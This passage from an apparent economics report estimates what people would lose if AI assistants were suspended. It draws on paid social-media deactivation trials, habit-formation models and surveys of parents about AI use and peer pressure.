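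AI assistants should show less of this effect because their usefulness depends less on who else has them. People's behavior after losing one assistant is therefore a better guide to a wider suspension than the same evidence would be for TikTok.

### Are AI assistants more like TikTok or Maps?

No published study appears to have put a price on losing AI assistants when classmates, colleagues or business rivals lose them too. If assistants kept the same share of their value as Maps did, the $14.4 billion would fall to about $5 billion, and if they resembled TikTok, it would be negative. Neither figure is an estimate, but they show how much the value could depend on whether other people lose access too.

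The argument that assistants resemble TikTok rests on competition, since few people use an assistant to keep up with friends. Suppose two freelance translators bid for the same jobs. An assistant saves each $30 of effort a month, and one who gives it up alone also loses $80 of business. Each would therefore want $110 to give it up alone. If both gave it up, they would share the jobs as before and each would lose only the $30. Competition more than triples the price, but it doesn't create a trap, because both translators are still better off than if neither had an assistant. They would be in a trap only if using it did them some harm, such as eroding their skills, that outweighed the effort it saves.

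Parents seem to see their children's schooling in this way. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 1,992 parents of teenagers the most they would pay to give their child a three-month premium AI subscription worth $60. Parents answered for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. For one parent in a hundred, the answer for the case closest to the real share could take effect.

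In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, the average offer rose by $1.83 for every ten-point increase in other teenagers' use. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a press release on the published version, reports a rise of more than 60%, or about $11, over the whole range. Some parents also read that students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. This made them more pessimistic about AI but hardly changed what they would pay. It did make them more likely to prefer that no student could use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

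Follow-up experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents offered more because they felt pressure to keep up, rather than because wide use made the product seem good. Telling parents about higher use did not clearly raise their opinion of the product's quality or lower their support for a ban. In one follow-up, with 200 parents who had all read about the risks, most said they would not let their child use AI if no classmates did.

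The number of parents caught in the trap is harder to estimate. In the main experiment, 458 parents, or 46%, wanted AI off limits to all students yet let their own teenager use it. When asked why, only a fifth mentioned falling behind, or about 9% of all the parents. The researchers treat that fifth as a minimum, because people don't always write down their real reasons. But others gave reasons that involve no trap, such as allowing AI only outside schoolwork or being unable to control what the child does.

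The experiment also did not test a suspension. Parents were pricing a premium plan for someone else while free assistants remained available, and no scenario put other teenagers' use below 20%. If the linear relationship held down to zero, parents would still offer about half of what they offer when 80% of teenagers use AI. That half would reflect the tool's direct usefulness, though this is hard to reconcile with the many parents who would not allow AI at all if classmates went without. Only half of the people who tried the comprehension question passed it, so the results describe the more attentive parents.

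Adults feel pressure to use AI at work as well. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 44% of employed Americans use AI for work and that 31% say their job requires it. Someone whose job requires an assistant might demand a large sum to abstain alone, since they could be fired for refusing to use it. If everyone's assistants were switched off, the requirement would lapse, and they might lose very little. Young people expect the same pressure. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in which 48% thought they would need to know how to use AI at work. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that the share who felt excited about AI had dropped from 36% to 22% in a year.

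*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave up some of their own resources to punish people who had used a language model. This suggests that some people resent others' use of AI, but it doesn't show that they would want to lose the tool themselves.

A YouGov poll found that 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, rising to 55% of those aged 18 to 24, according to TechRadar's *It's not just you*. Both figures are also closer to the 57% of American students who would prefer a world without TikTok than to the 5% who would prefer one without Maps. But respondents to the YouGov poll didn't have to give anything up, and the question covered all generative AI, including image generators, so someone could want AI gone because of fake videos and still miss the assistant that helps with their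 tax return.

The best argument that assistants resemble Maps is how people use them. People mostly want information, advice and help with writing, and much of that is useful whoever else has the tool. Someone asking whether a rash needs a doctor, for example, isn't competing with anybody. Among the students who would rather live without Instagram, just 8% said they kept using it for productivity or convenience. Among the few who would rather live without Maps, 69% gave that reason.

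Demand that rises with other people's use also doesn't always mean that non-users are suffering. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that choosing AI increased people's regret, but less so when the researchers presented AI use as the norm. Other people's use can make using AI more comfortable, which raises *u*(1, *X*) in the model, without making it worse to go without AI.

How closely the price for quitting alone matches the loss in a suspension therefore probably differs by task. For private questions, the two should be close, with the price a little lower for people who could otherwise borrow a colleague's access. For homework and competitive work, the price probably overstates the loss, perhaps by a lot, provided the suspension also covers rivals. A national suspension would cover a student's classmates, but an exporter would still lose business to competitors abroad who kept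 their assistants.

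## Paid breaks from social media: effects on well-being and time

The students who put a price on a shared break from TikTok or Instagram never had to take one. In other trials, thousands of people gave up Facebook, Instagram or the internet on their phones, and researchers recorded how they felt and how they spent their time. On average they felt slightly better than people who kept their access, even though researchers generally had to pay them to give it up.

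### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook users in the weeks before the November 2018 US midterm elections. Their recruitment advertisement offered money for taking part in research on internet browsing and did not mention giving up Facebook, so it did not especially appeal to people who already wanted to quit. About 1.9 million users saw it, and 2,743 eventually named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks.

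A computer then made each of them an offer. As in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, anyone who had asked for less than the offer had to leave Facebook and received the money. But the computer offered $102 to about a third of participants, a random amount to about one in 500, and nothing to the rest. Participants didn't know the range of offers, and theirs might be random, so their best strategy was still to state the lowest amount they would accept. Allcott and colleagues chose $102 because their pilot study suggested that many people would ask for exactly $100.

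About 61% of participants asked for less than $102 to leave Facebook. Of these, 580 were randomly chosen to get the offer and left, while the other 1,081 got no offer and stayed. The experiment provides no evidence about how leaving would affect the remaining 39% of participants, who asked for more. Software checked the leavers' public profile pages about four times a day and found them inactive 90% of the time. All but 24 of the 1,661 people in the two groups completed the final survey.

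Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People who left reported spending more time watching television alone (up 0.17 SD), doing other offline activities alone (0.25 SD) and being with friends and family (0.16 SD). They reported spending less time on other social media and the rest of the internet. However, when given a minute to list friends they had met in person that week, they did not name significantly more than people who had stayed.

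Participants who took the paid break spent eight minutes a day less on news, a fall of 15%, and did not clearly turn to newspapers or television instead. On a ten-question quiz about recent events, they scored an average of 0.14 points lower than the 7.26 of those who stayed. An overall index of news knowledge, which also covers attention to politics, fell by 0.19 standard deviations (SD), and an index of political polarization fell by 0.16 SD.

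Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Happiness, for example, rose by 0.12 points from an average of 4.47 on a seven-point scale. The effect did not grow over the four weeks. About 80% of those who took the break said it had been good for them, but the effects varied a lot from person to person. One participant told interviewers they were "way less stressed", while another felt "very cut off from people that I like".

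Participants asked high prices to give up Facebook for four weeks. Allcott and colleagues found a median of $100 and a mean of $180, after weighting the sample to resemble American Facebook users and capping answers at $1,000. Almost a fifth of participants wanted more than $500. Across 172 million American users, the mean implies a consumer surplus of $31 billion over the four weeks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found a median of about $48 for a month. The rules of the 2018 trial probably explain some of the difference. All participants used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and knew the researchers would check on them. They also had to deactivate their accounts, which could interrupt other apps they opened with a Facebook login.

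### Six weeks off before the 2020 election

Two members of the same team repeated the experiment on a much larger scale before the 2020 presidential election, with Meta's help. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel trials with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds, and the trials admitted only those willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week.

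A randomly chosen 27% of participants could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying away for just the first week, so the results measure the effect of five extra weeks. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, but the outside academics took no pay, had the final say over the analysis and could publish whatever they found.

The surveys asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, from "never" to "all of the time". The table compares the gains with those of the 2018 trial, whose combined index also covers things such as life satisfaction, loneliness and boredom.

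| Improvement in SD | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.09 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Combined index | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |

An effect of 0.060 SD would move the median user from the 50th to the 52.4th percentile of emotional state. The average change across all three feelings and both platforms is equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, Republicans in the sample scored 0.48 SD better than Democrats after adjustment for other characteristics.

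Some groups seemed to benefit more than others. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, and leaving Facebook improved it more for people over 35 than for younger users. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, so the results are tentative and need to be tested in later research.

Over a quarter of participants also let the researchers track how long they used each app on their phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes because the other 28 went to Instagram, browsers, YouTube and similar apps. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, and essentially all of that time went to other apps.

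This contradicts what people reported in 2018, when they said they had spent less time on other apps. Phone records are more reliable than memory, although they leave out time on computers. The rules had also changed. In 2018, signing in to apps such as Spotify or Tinder with a Facebook login reactivated the Facebook account, which gave people a reason to avoid those apps. In 2020, they could keep using Facebook logins. The pandemic also meant there was less to do away from home in 2020.

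So the 2020 trials mostly compare Facebook and Instagram with other things on the same phone. For the same reason, a trial that removed only one AI assistant would provide little evidence of how people would fare without any.

### Shorter breaks and blocked phones

*The economic effects of Facebook* (Mosquera, Odunowo and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment, run in 2017 with more than 1,765 people. The researchers asked participants how much a week of Facebook was worth to them, then randomly assigned them to a week without it or to normal use. Those who went without Facebook consumed less news and were less likely to recognise politically skewed stories. They also reported being less depressed and took up healthier activities, and the effects were strongest for men.

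Mosquera and colleagues put the value of the week at $67. According to Allcott and colleagues, an earlier version of the study gave a mean of $25 and a median of $15, so the published figure is hard to rely on. The team behind the 2020 trials later expressed the well-being results in standard deviations and found a gain of only 0.02 SD. That estimate comes from 151 people, too few to rule out an effect as large as the 0.09 SD in the 2018 trial.

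Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) removed much more than one app. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, 467 people agreed to install software that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half started at once, while the others served as the comparison group for two weeks and then had their turn.

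Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. People reported spending more time socialising in person, exercising and being in nature. Well-being improved by 0.46, mental health by 0.57, and performance on a computer test of sustained attention by 0.24.

These numbers are not comparable with the 0.09 from the 2018 Facebook trial. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, whereas the Facebook researchers divided by the standard deviation between people. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores before and after the break, and scores are equally spread both times, then

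effect in ordinary SD = effect in SD of changes × √(2(1 − *r*))

With a correlation of 0.8, for instance, 0.46 shrinks to 0.29. Castelo and colleagues also texted participants four times a week to ask how they felt, and the blocked group reported feeling 0.33 SD better than the comparison group. That is still more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2018. The effect may be larger because people whose phones can't go online have no other app to turn to.

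But only 266 of the 467 participants set up the software, and 119, about a quarter, kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Those who did improved only slightly more than the whole group (0.50 compared with 0.45 for well-being, with both rounds pooled). Either a few days of blocking helps nearly as much as ten, or something other than the block produced part of the gain, such as deciding to use the phone less.

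Two of the study's more striking results are weaker than they look. Castelo and colleagues report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. But if each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, and the three were independent, 87.5% would improve on at least one without any treatment. They also report that depression symptoms improved by more than the effect of antidepressants. Drug trials, however, subtract the improvement of people on a placebo, and blocking a phone has no placebo equivalent. Castelo and colleagues also caution that their sample and treatment differ greatly from clinical ones.

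The compliance figures may matter more for a suspension than the mood scores. Three-quarters of the people who volunteered for the block failed to keep it on for ten days, and a suspension would also apply to people who never volunteered.

### What the pooled trials add up to

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, conflict on whether breaks help. In *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction*, Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of giving up one or more platforms completely. The studies had 4,674 participants, including comparison groups that did not abstain. The average effect was 0.03 standard deviations on positive feelings, −0.01 on negative feelings and 0.03 on life satisfaction, and none of these differed reliably from zero. Longer breaks did no better than shorter ones, although few lasted more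 than a week.

This null result is only weak evidence against the large trials. The confidence interval for life satisfaction runs from −0.17 to 0.22, which includes the 0.12 that Allcott and colleagues found for the same outcome in 2018. Some of the ten studies also barely tested a break. In one, only 13.7% of participants stayed off social media for the whole week. When Lemahieu and colleagues left out studies that compared people only with their own earlier scores, the effect on positive feelings rose to 0.13, which is borderline significant.

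The method also gives small trials a lot of influence. When results differ widely, meta-analysts usually assume that each trial measures a somewhat different true effect. They weight each trial by 1 / (τ² + *s*²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects across trials and *s*² is the trial's own sampling variance. Lemahieu and colleagues estimated τ² at 0.05 for life satisfaction. A trial with groups of 580 and 1,081, like the one in 2018, has an *s*² of about 0.003 and a weight of about 19. A trial with 40 people in each group has an *s*² of 0.05 and a weight of 10. The larger trial has about twenty times as many participants but only about twice the weight.

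In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) included trials that limited social media use as well as trials that stopped it. Across 32 articles and 5,544 people, well-being improved by 0.17 SD (margin of error 0.08 to 0.27). They call this weak support for restricting social media. Most participants were women, and the average age was 23.

*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, reports an improvement of 0.28 SD in depression. The effect was significant in the trials that limited use but not in those that required complete abstention. The difference between the two kinds of trial could easily be due to chance, so these results do not show that cutting down works better than stopping.

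The 2020 trials have far more participants than all of these studies combined, so their estimates are much more precise. For Facebook, the margin of error is about ±0.03 SD, which rules out an effect of 0.17 SD among the people who took part. The averages from small trials are therefore probably too high for ordinary adults who give up a single platform, but they could still be right for students or for people who give up every platform at once.

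### Could something else explain the gains?

People know when they are taking a break, so those who expect a "digital detox" to help may feel better for that reason alone, or say they do to please the researchers. In the 2018 trial, Allcott and colleagues asked participants whether they thought the researchers had an agenda. About 62% saw none or weren't sure, and this share hardly differed between the groups. The results were also similar whether or not participants believed the researchers wanted to show that Facebook was bad.

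That check addresses participants' wish to please the researchers better than it addresses their expectations. A person can think the researchers are neutral and still believe that a month off Facebook is healthy. Expectations may have affected the results, because answers to daily text messages asking how participants felt at that moment improved by only 0.01 to 0.06 SD, and none of these gains were significant. The gains were clearer on questions about the past four weeks as a whole, where beliefs about the break can more easily influence the answer. In the mobile internet trial, however, answers to text messages did show a clear effect.

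The Instagram result looks fairly convincing alone, but less so as one of 61 outcomes in the study, most of them political. If leaving Instagram did nothing, chance would produce an effect on emotional state at least this large only 1.6% of the time. But with 61 tests and no real effects, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Allcott and colleagues therefore also calculated an adjusted figure, which estimates the share of false alarms if this result and every stronger one were counted as real. The figure is 0.2% for Facebook but 13.9% for Instagram, well above the 5% limit they had set in advance. The Instagram effect is in the same direction as the Facebook effect and may well be real, but this trial doesn't establish that it is.

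Critics go further and call even the Facebook effect trivial. In Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025), the psychologist Christopher Ferguson argues that a psychological effect must reach 0.21 SD to be distinguished from noise and 0.41 SD before people might notice it. He adds that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and that researchers can learn little about ordinary use from the weeks before an election.

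The first threshold is too strict for a randomised trial of this size, where chance would rarely produce a difference of 0.06 SD. Ferguson's case is better if "noise" includes a small, systematic bias in how people answer, because a larger sample would not remove it. The second threshold applies to individuals, and some may meet it even when the average is far below it. If one person in seven gained 0.41 SD and everybody else gained nothing, the average would be about 0.06 SD. People who were more politically engaged did not gain significantly more, so this comparison provides no evidence that the election produced the effect.

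Whether 0.06 SD is too small to matter makes little difference to predicting how people would react to a suspension. If it is too small, then the average participant spent five extra weeks without Facebook and felt about the same.

### The people who wanted more money

The average participant in these trials is not the average user, because the trials left out everyone who wanted more than the researchers would pay. Suppose ten people use a service. Six would leave for $50 and would feel one point better on a 100-point scale after a month away. The other four want $300 and would feel four points worse, perhaps because they find customers there or use it to keep in touch with family abroad. A trial that offers $102 admits the first six, splits them at random and correctly finds a gain of one point. But a ban would remove all ten, and the average would fall by a point:

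(6 × 1 − 4 × 4) / 10 = −1

Neither randomisation nor a larger sample can correct this if the offer stays at $102.

In the 2018 trial, the 61% who asked for less than $102 gained 0.09 SD in well-being. If the excluded 39% would have lost 0.14 SD, the average effect on all participants would have been zero. Nobody knows how they would have responded. Among the people they admitted, Allcott and colleagues found that those who asked for more than the median price generally responded much like those who asked for less. Only the effect on polarization clearly differed.

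This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison only goes up to $102, and almost a fifth of the full sample wanted more than $500. Raising the offer to $500 would have allowed about four in five people to qualify, but paying 580 of them would have cost $290,000 instead of about $59,000.

Low response rates, as well as price, affected who took part. In 2020, fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, mainly because so few clicked on the invitation. Weighting can make a sample match all users on age, politics or time spent on the platform, but not on how much they would miss it.

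The same bias would affect a trial with AI assistants. Judging by the demand curve for AI tools, 29% of users would refuse $100 to give up the tools for a month, so the trial would leave out many of the people who rely on assistants most.

### Why people want money to leave

It seems odd that people ask for $100 to give up Facebook if they feel slightly better without it. This is partly because the figures describe different people. The mean price of $180 includes those who wanted $500 or more, while the gain in well-being comes only from those who asked for less than $102. The prices are also low per hour. For someone who uses Facebook an hour a day, $100 for four weeks is less than $4 an hour, and even a mildly useful or entertaining service could be worth that. Still, a person who asks for $50 wants to be paid for a change that will, on average, improve their mood.

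One explanation is that people have poor self-control and open the app out of habit more often than they would like. Before the 2018 break, two-thirds of participants agreed that people who spent less time on Facebook would soon realise they didn't miss it. But someone who knows they overuse Facebook should welcome a paid, supervised break and ask for very little money to take it. Poor self-control can explain high prices only if people don't recognise it in themselves, or if the habit is strong enough to raise the price they name.

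People may also misjudge how Facebook will make them feel, but such errors can explain only a small part of the price they ask to give it up. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants expected 20 minutes on Facebook to make them feel better, and it made them feel worse. If these errors were the main cause, prices should have fallen sharply after people spent a month without the service, but they fell only modestly.

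A third possibility is that the well-being questions miss much of what people use Facebook for. *Is this a lot or a little?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) proposes a simple model in which the platforms help people achieve practical aims, such as staying in touch with friends, while causing them "a very modest annoyance". The 2018 trial offers some support for this. People who left Facebook knew less about the news, and some regretted not being able to post about family birthdays or take part in online groups. They also agreed more strongly than the comparison group that people would miss Facebook if they used it less, even though most thought the break had done them good.

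The two measures are far apart when both are expressed in dollars. In the same data, a gain of 0.09 SD in well-being is associated with about $30,000 of extra annual income, or roughly $2,300 over four weeks. If people wanted only a high score on the questionnaire, they should have been willing to pay a large sum for the break. Allcott and colleagues point out that the income figure is so high because income and well-being are only weakly related. People still work hard for higher incomes, so they evidently care about things that such questions barely measure.

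The prices also have weaknesses. After participants learned that they would get $102 for the first four weeks, they asked for much more to stay away for another four. Some had good reasons, since eight weeks away takes more planning than four. But their comments suggested that the $102 had also become an anchor, shifting their own figure towards it. The collective traps that Bursztyn and colleagues describe could also affect the prices, since people might want compensation for missing out while their friends stay.

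For AI assistants, the third explanation probably matters most, because a questionnaire about happiness and anxiety would not measure the extra time people took to finish invoices or code.

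## What people do when access returns

Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, ending on 8 November 2018. Nearly nine in ten were back within about a week, but they said they used Facebook less than people who had never left. If the break had made them want Facebook more, as going without cigarettes makes smokers want to smoke, they should have used it more.

### Facebook use after the 2018 trial

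In early December, Allcott and colleagues asked participants how long they had spent on the Facebook app over the past week. Those who had taken the break reported spending about 11 minutes a day less than the comparison group, or 22% less. This was close to the reduction they had planned when the break ended.

The figure relies heavily on people's own estimates. According to Allcott and colleagues, iPhone owners copied the number from their phone's battery report, but everyone else guessed. People who had recently told researchers they planned to cut down had a reason to guess low. Among the iPhone owners, use was only 8% lower, which is not statistically significant. The test statistic implies a margin of error from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 5%, so the break may have had a large effect on use or none.

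The software checks of people's profiles are more reliable. One week after the trial, 11% of those who had taken the break were still off Facebook, versus 3% of the comparison group. After nine weeks, the shares were 5% and 2.5%, so the break kept only about one person in forty away for that long.

Some of those who returned to Facebook took the app off their phones and visited only on a computer, or looked at their groups but now skipped the news feed. People who had thought well of Facebook before the trial were less likely to cut back.

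### The price of a second month

Lower use could mean that people had lost the habit or that they had found they didn't miss Facebook much. To see whether the break had changed its value to them in a way they hadn't expected, Allcott and colleagues asked for prices at three points:

1. On 11 October, participants named their price for staying off Facebook in weeks one to four.
2. Immediately after learning whether they would be paid to leave for those weeks, they named a price for weeks five to eight.
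3. On 8 November, when one group had spent four weeks without Facebook and the other had not, both groups named a price for weeks five to eight again.

The October and November prices for weeks five to eight each had a 50% chance of being the one that counted.

The change between those two prices reflects the effect of the break. If someone correctly predicted in October how a month away would affect her, her answer already allowed for it, so only a surprise should change it. The comparison group's prices show what would have changed anyway. They rose, partly because some people didn't want to be off Facebook over Thanksgiving. As an invented example, suppose the average price falls from $100 to $90 among people who took the break and rises from $70 to $75 among those who didn't. The effect of the break is then −$10 − $5 = −$15.

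The break lowered prices by an estimated $14 to $18, or up to 14% of the October price, depending on how the researchers capped extreme answers. The true fall may be smaller, because the $102 offer anchored the October prices, and that effect may have partly worn off by November even without the break.

In an early draft of the paper on their 2017 experiment, Mosquera and Odunowo (2018) found that the value people placed on a week's use rose by 15%, rather than falling, after a break of just one week. With only 151 people, the rise could be due to chance. It could also be real, if people wanted to catch up on the news and invitations they had missed.

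### Habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, built a model that can be used to predict how use recovers after a break. They define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today increases the desire to use it later. People have self-control problems if they use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

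The model represents habit as a stock of past use, which builds up as people use the app and fades when they don't:

next period's stock = *ρ* × (this period's stock + this period's use)

The decay parameter *ρ* lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.3, then 30% of the old stock and of the latest use carries over into the next period. In the simplest version of the model, the stock then affects use as follows:

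use = *a* + *λ* × stock

Here *λ* is the effect of past use on present desire, and *a* is how much the person would use the app with no habit. Part of *a* comes from temptation, the extra appeal the app has at the moment of use compared with when the person was planning their day.

In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. While the payments lasted, the bonus group used these apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a reduction of 39%. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the following three weeks and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

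These three figures determine *ρ* and *λ*. A cut of 56 minutes lowers the next period's stock by 56*ρ* and its use by 56*λρ*. Use was 19 minutes lower, so *λρ* is 0.34. One period later, the stock is lower by *ρ*(56*ρ* + 19), so use is lower by 0.34 × (56*ρ* + 19). This equals 12 minutes when *ρ* is about 0.3, which makes *λ* a little over 1.1. With the unrounded data, *λ* is 1.15.

Participants predicted the lasting effect of the bonus fairly accurately. But they barely cut their use in the three weeks between hearing about the bonus and being able to earn it, even though a weaker habit would have made it easier to earn. People warned of a coming suspension may also do little to cut back beforehand.

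To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave a separate random selection of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most users could not override it immediately. Participants were neither required nor paid to set limits, yet use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits strict enough to affect them. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to without it.

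In the model, self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about double the effect of the limits, because giving in to temptation also builds the habit. With *ρ* at 0.3 and *λ* at 1.15, permanently cutting one minute a day of overuse eventually reduces daily use by about two minutes. This doubling did not appear in the experiment, where the effect of the limits shrank slightly over the twelve weeks rather than growing as it does in the model.

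The average also hides large differences between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It puts the average loss from overuse at $4.62 over three weeks. That is much less than the $100 the median user in 2018 wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks, so people can use a service more than they would like and still value it highly.

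### A four-week break in the model

Suppose Ana has long used an app for 60 minutes a day. With *ρ* at 0.3 and *λ* at 1.15, her stock has settled at 25.7, which accounts for about 30 of those minutes. She would use the app for the other 30 even without a habit. She then stops completely for four weeks. Each period in the table lasts four weeks, instead of the experiment's three, to keep the arithmetic simple.

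| Period | Stock at the start | Minutes of use a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 25.7 | 60 |
| Break | 25.7 | 0 |
| Weeks 1–4 after | 7.7 | 39 |
| Weeks 5–8 after | 14.1 | 47 |
| Weeks 9–12 after | 18.2 | 51 |
| Weeks 13–16 after | 20.9 | 54 |

Ana's use is 34% below normal in the first four weeks after the break and 22% below in the next four. Participants in the 2018 trial reported their use nearly four weeks after their break ended, so their 22% reduction is at the low end of what the model predicts, and the 8% reduction in iPhone records is well below it. The model may overstate how long the effects of a break last, or its single set of numbers for six kinds of app may not fit Facebook.

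Ana's use climbs back towards 60 minutes but never exceeds it. A break can only lower the stock, so this version of the model can't produce a rebound above the old level. Something other than habit would have to explain such a rebound.

### Craving and relapse in the first days

Psychologists have looked for withdrawal symptoms, such as craving and low mood, by questioning people several times a day during short breaks. The clearest evidence comes from *A Week Without Using Social Media* (Stieger and Lewetz, 2018), in which 152 people were asked to stay off social media for seven days. Craving and boredom rose significantly (regression coefficients of 0.10 and 0.12), as did the social pressure people felt to be online (0.19). About 59% went back on social media at least once during the week, but the study found no substantial rebound over the following four days.

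The lapses were less serious than the word "relapse" suggests. *Taking just one week off from social media causes withdrawal symptoms*, a news article on the study, reports that people lapsed less than twice on average, for about three minutes at a time. Stieger called the symptoms mild.

Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, looked for the same withdrawal symptoms in 51 British students, a third of whom met a proposed threshold for disordered use. Only seven stayed off social media all week, though the group cut its average use from 208 to 35 minutes a day. Their craving did not rise. In a laboratory task that let them earn time on social media by pressing a key repeatedly, they worked no harder after the week than before it. Students with more signs of problematic use did not have stronger withdrawal symptoms.

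In the three days after the restriction ended, the students spent an average of 146 minutes a day on social media, 30% less than before it began. Their average positive feelings, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 48 before the week of restriction to 45 during it and 41 afterwards. There was no comparison group, so the decline may have had nothing to do with social media. Mood results were available for only 35 of the 51 students.

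The best example of use returning in full comes from Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025), in *Causal effects of social media use*. In May and June 2022, they limited 35 Flemish students to 30 minutes of social media a day for two weeks, while another 32 carried on as usual. Software on the students' phones recorded the following averages:

| Minutes a day on social media | Before | During | Two weeks after |
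|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to 30 minutes | 84 | 20 | 80 |
| No limit | 80 | 81 | 103 |

Maerevoet and colleagues conclude that use recovered completely, with no sign that students were making up for lost time. That is true if each group is compared with its own starting point, but students without a limit increased their use by 23 minutes a day, while those who had been restricted ended 4 minutes below where they started. If use would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the restriction reduced later use by about 27 minutes a day. A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives a margin of error of about 19 minutes either way. Even this trial is therefore weak evidence that the effect of a break disappears within two weeks.

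None of these studies found that a break caused a group to use social media more than before. There are hints that it might have this effect on some individuals. Wadsley and Ihssen cite earlier work in which people who felt more cut off during 48 hours without Facebook went on to use it more heavily, but those people may have depended on Facebook more to begin with.

People can also return to a service without craving it. In *Social media and functional deterioration*, a survey of university students, over 70% of those who had uninstalled a social network said they had relapsed, but only about 22% of students reported discomfort when they couldn't use one. Robertson (2023), in *Social media use attitudes detox and craving in typical and frequent users*, found that British users aged 18 to 28 went back mainly for contact and information. Someone who reinstalls Instagram to find out where a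 party is has a practical reason that a month without the app won't remove.

### Postponed tasks

Habits weaken during a break while unfinished tasks accumulate, so use can jump when access returns even if people want the service less than before. Suppose Ana's app is an AI assistant and her use follows the same path as in the table. Over 28 days, she misses 1,680 minutes of use. If a fifth of that was for tasks she put off, she has 336 minutes of extra work to do when access returns. Clearing it in the first week adds 48 minutes a day to her new habit of 39, for a total of 87, which is 45% more than before the break. In the second week, she drops back to about 39 minutes a day.

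Even a small backlog would hide the weaker habit. Ana's use in the first week would exceed her old 60 minutes if more than about 9% of what she missed still needed doing. These figures are based on habits measured for social media and browsers, and habits with assistants could be stronger or weaker.

The social media trials were poorly suited to detecting a backlog because participants could keep messaging. Allcott and colleagues let participants keep Facebook Messenger, and the British and Flemish students could use apps such as WhatsApp. An unanswered message may still need attention a month later, whereas a missed holiday photo rarely does. Cutting off messages may also make a break more unpleasant. *Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness* describes a study in which students went 24 hours without any media, including messaging, and most commonly reacted with distress.

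When people lose an assistant, the only tasks that would pile up are those that can wait, still need doing and are hard to do another way. A translator might leave a long manual until the assistant returns, but she would write an email due tomorrow herself. Someone who wanted a recipe for Tuesday's dinner would have no use for it on Friday. So the backlog would probably grow quickly at first, then more slowly as deadlines passed and people found other methods.

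### When people did not choose to stop

The people in these trials agreed to stop or cut down, and many already wanted to use their phones less. In the 2020 experiment, about 40% of participants told Allcott and colleagues that they would ideally cut their phone use by more than a fifth. A break gave them a chance to do so. A suspension would also affect people who were happy with how much they used an assistant, and they would have less reason to limit their use once access returned. The weaker response among people who liked Facebook is consistent with this.

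Participants in the bonus experiment could also choose which minutes to give up. They presumably started with idle scrolling, which they could give up for $2.50 an hour with little regret, and they never resumed some of it. Suspending an AI assistant would take away valuable uses along with trivial ones. After a month without it, a programmer might no longer ask it for trivia but still use it on the first morning back to continue her unfinished code.

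A forced break could still teach people how much they need the assistant. Someone who would never have volunteered for one might find that she writes good letters unaided, and use the assistant less from then on. She might equally find that the work takes her twice as long, and return more convinced that she needs it.

A surge in use after a suspension could come from postponed work or from a stronger desire for the assistant, so it wouldn't prove that people were addicted. If postponed work caused the surge, it should consist largely of work requests and end once people had caught up. A stronger desire for the assistant should also increase casual use and last longer. Even without a surge, the suspension could have seriously disrupted people's work, because they might have done it slowly by hand or given up on it.

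## Trials in which people gave up AI assistants

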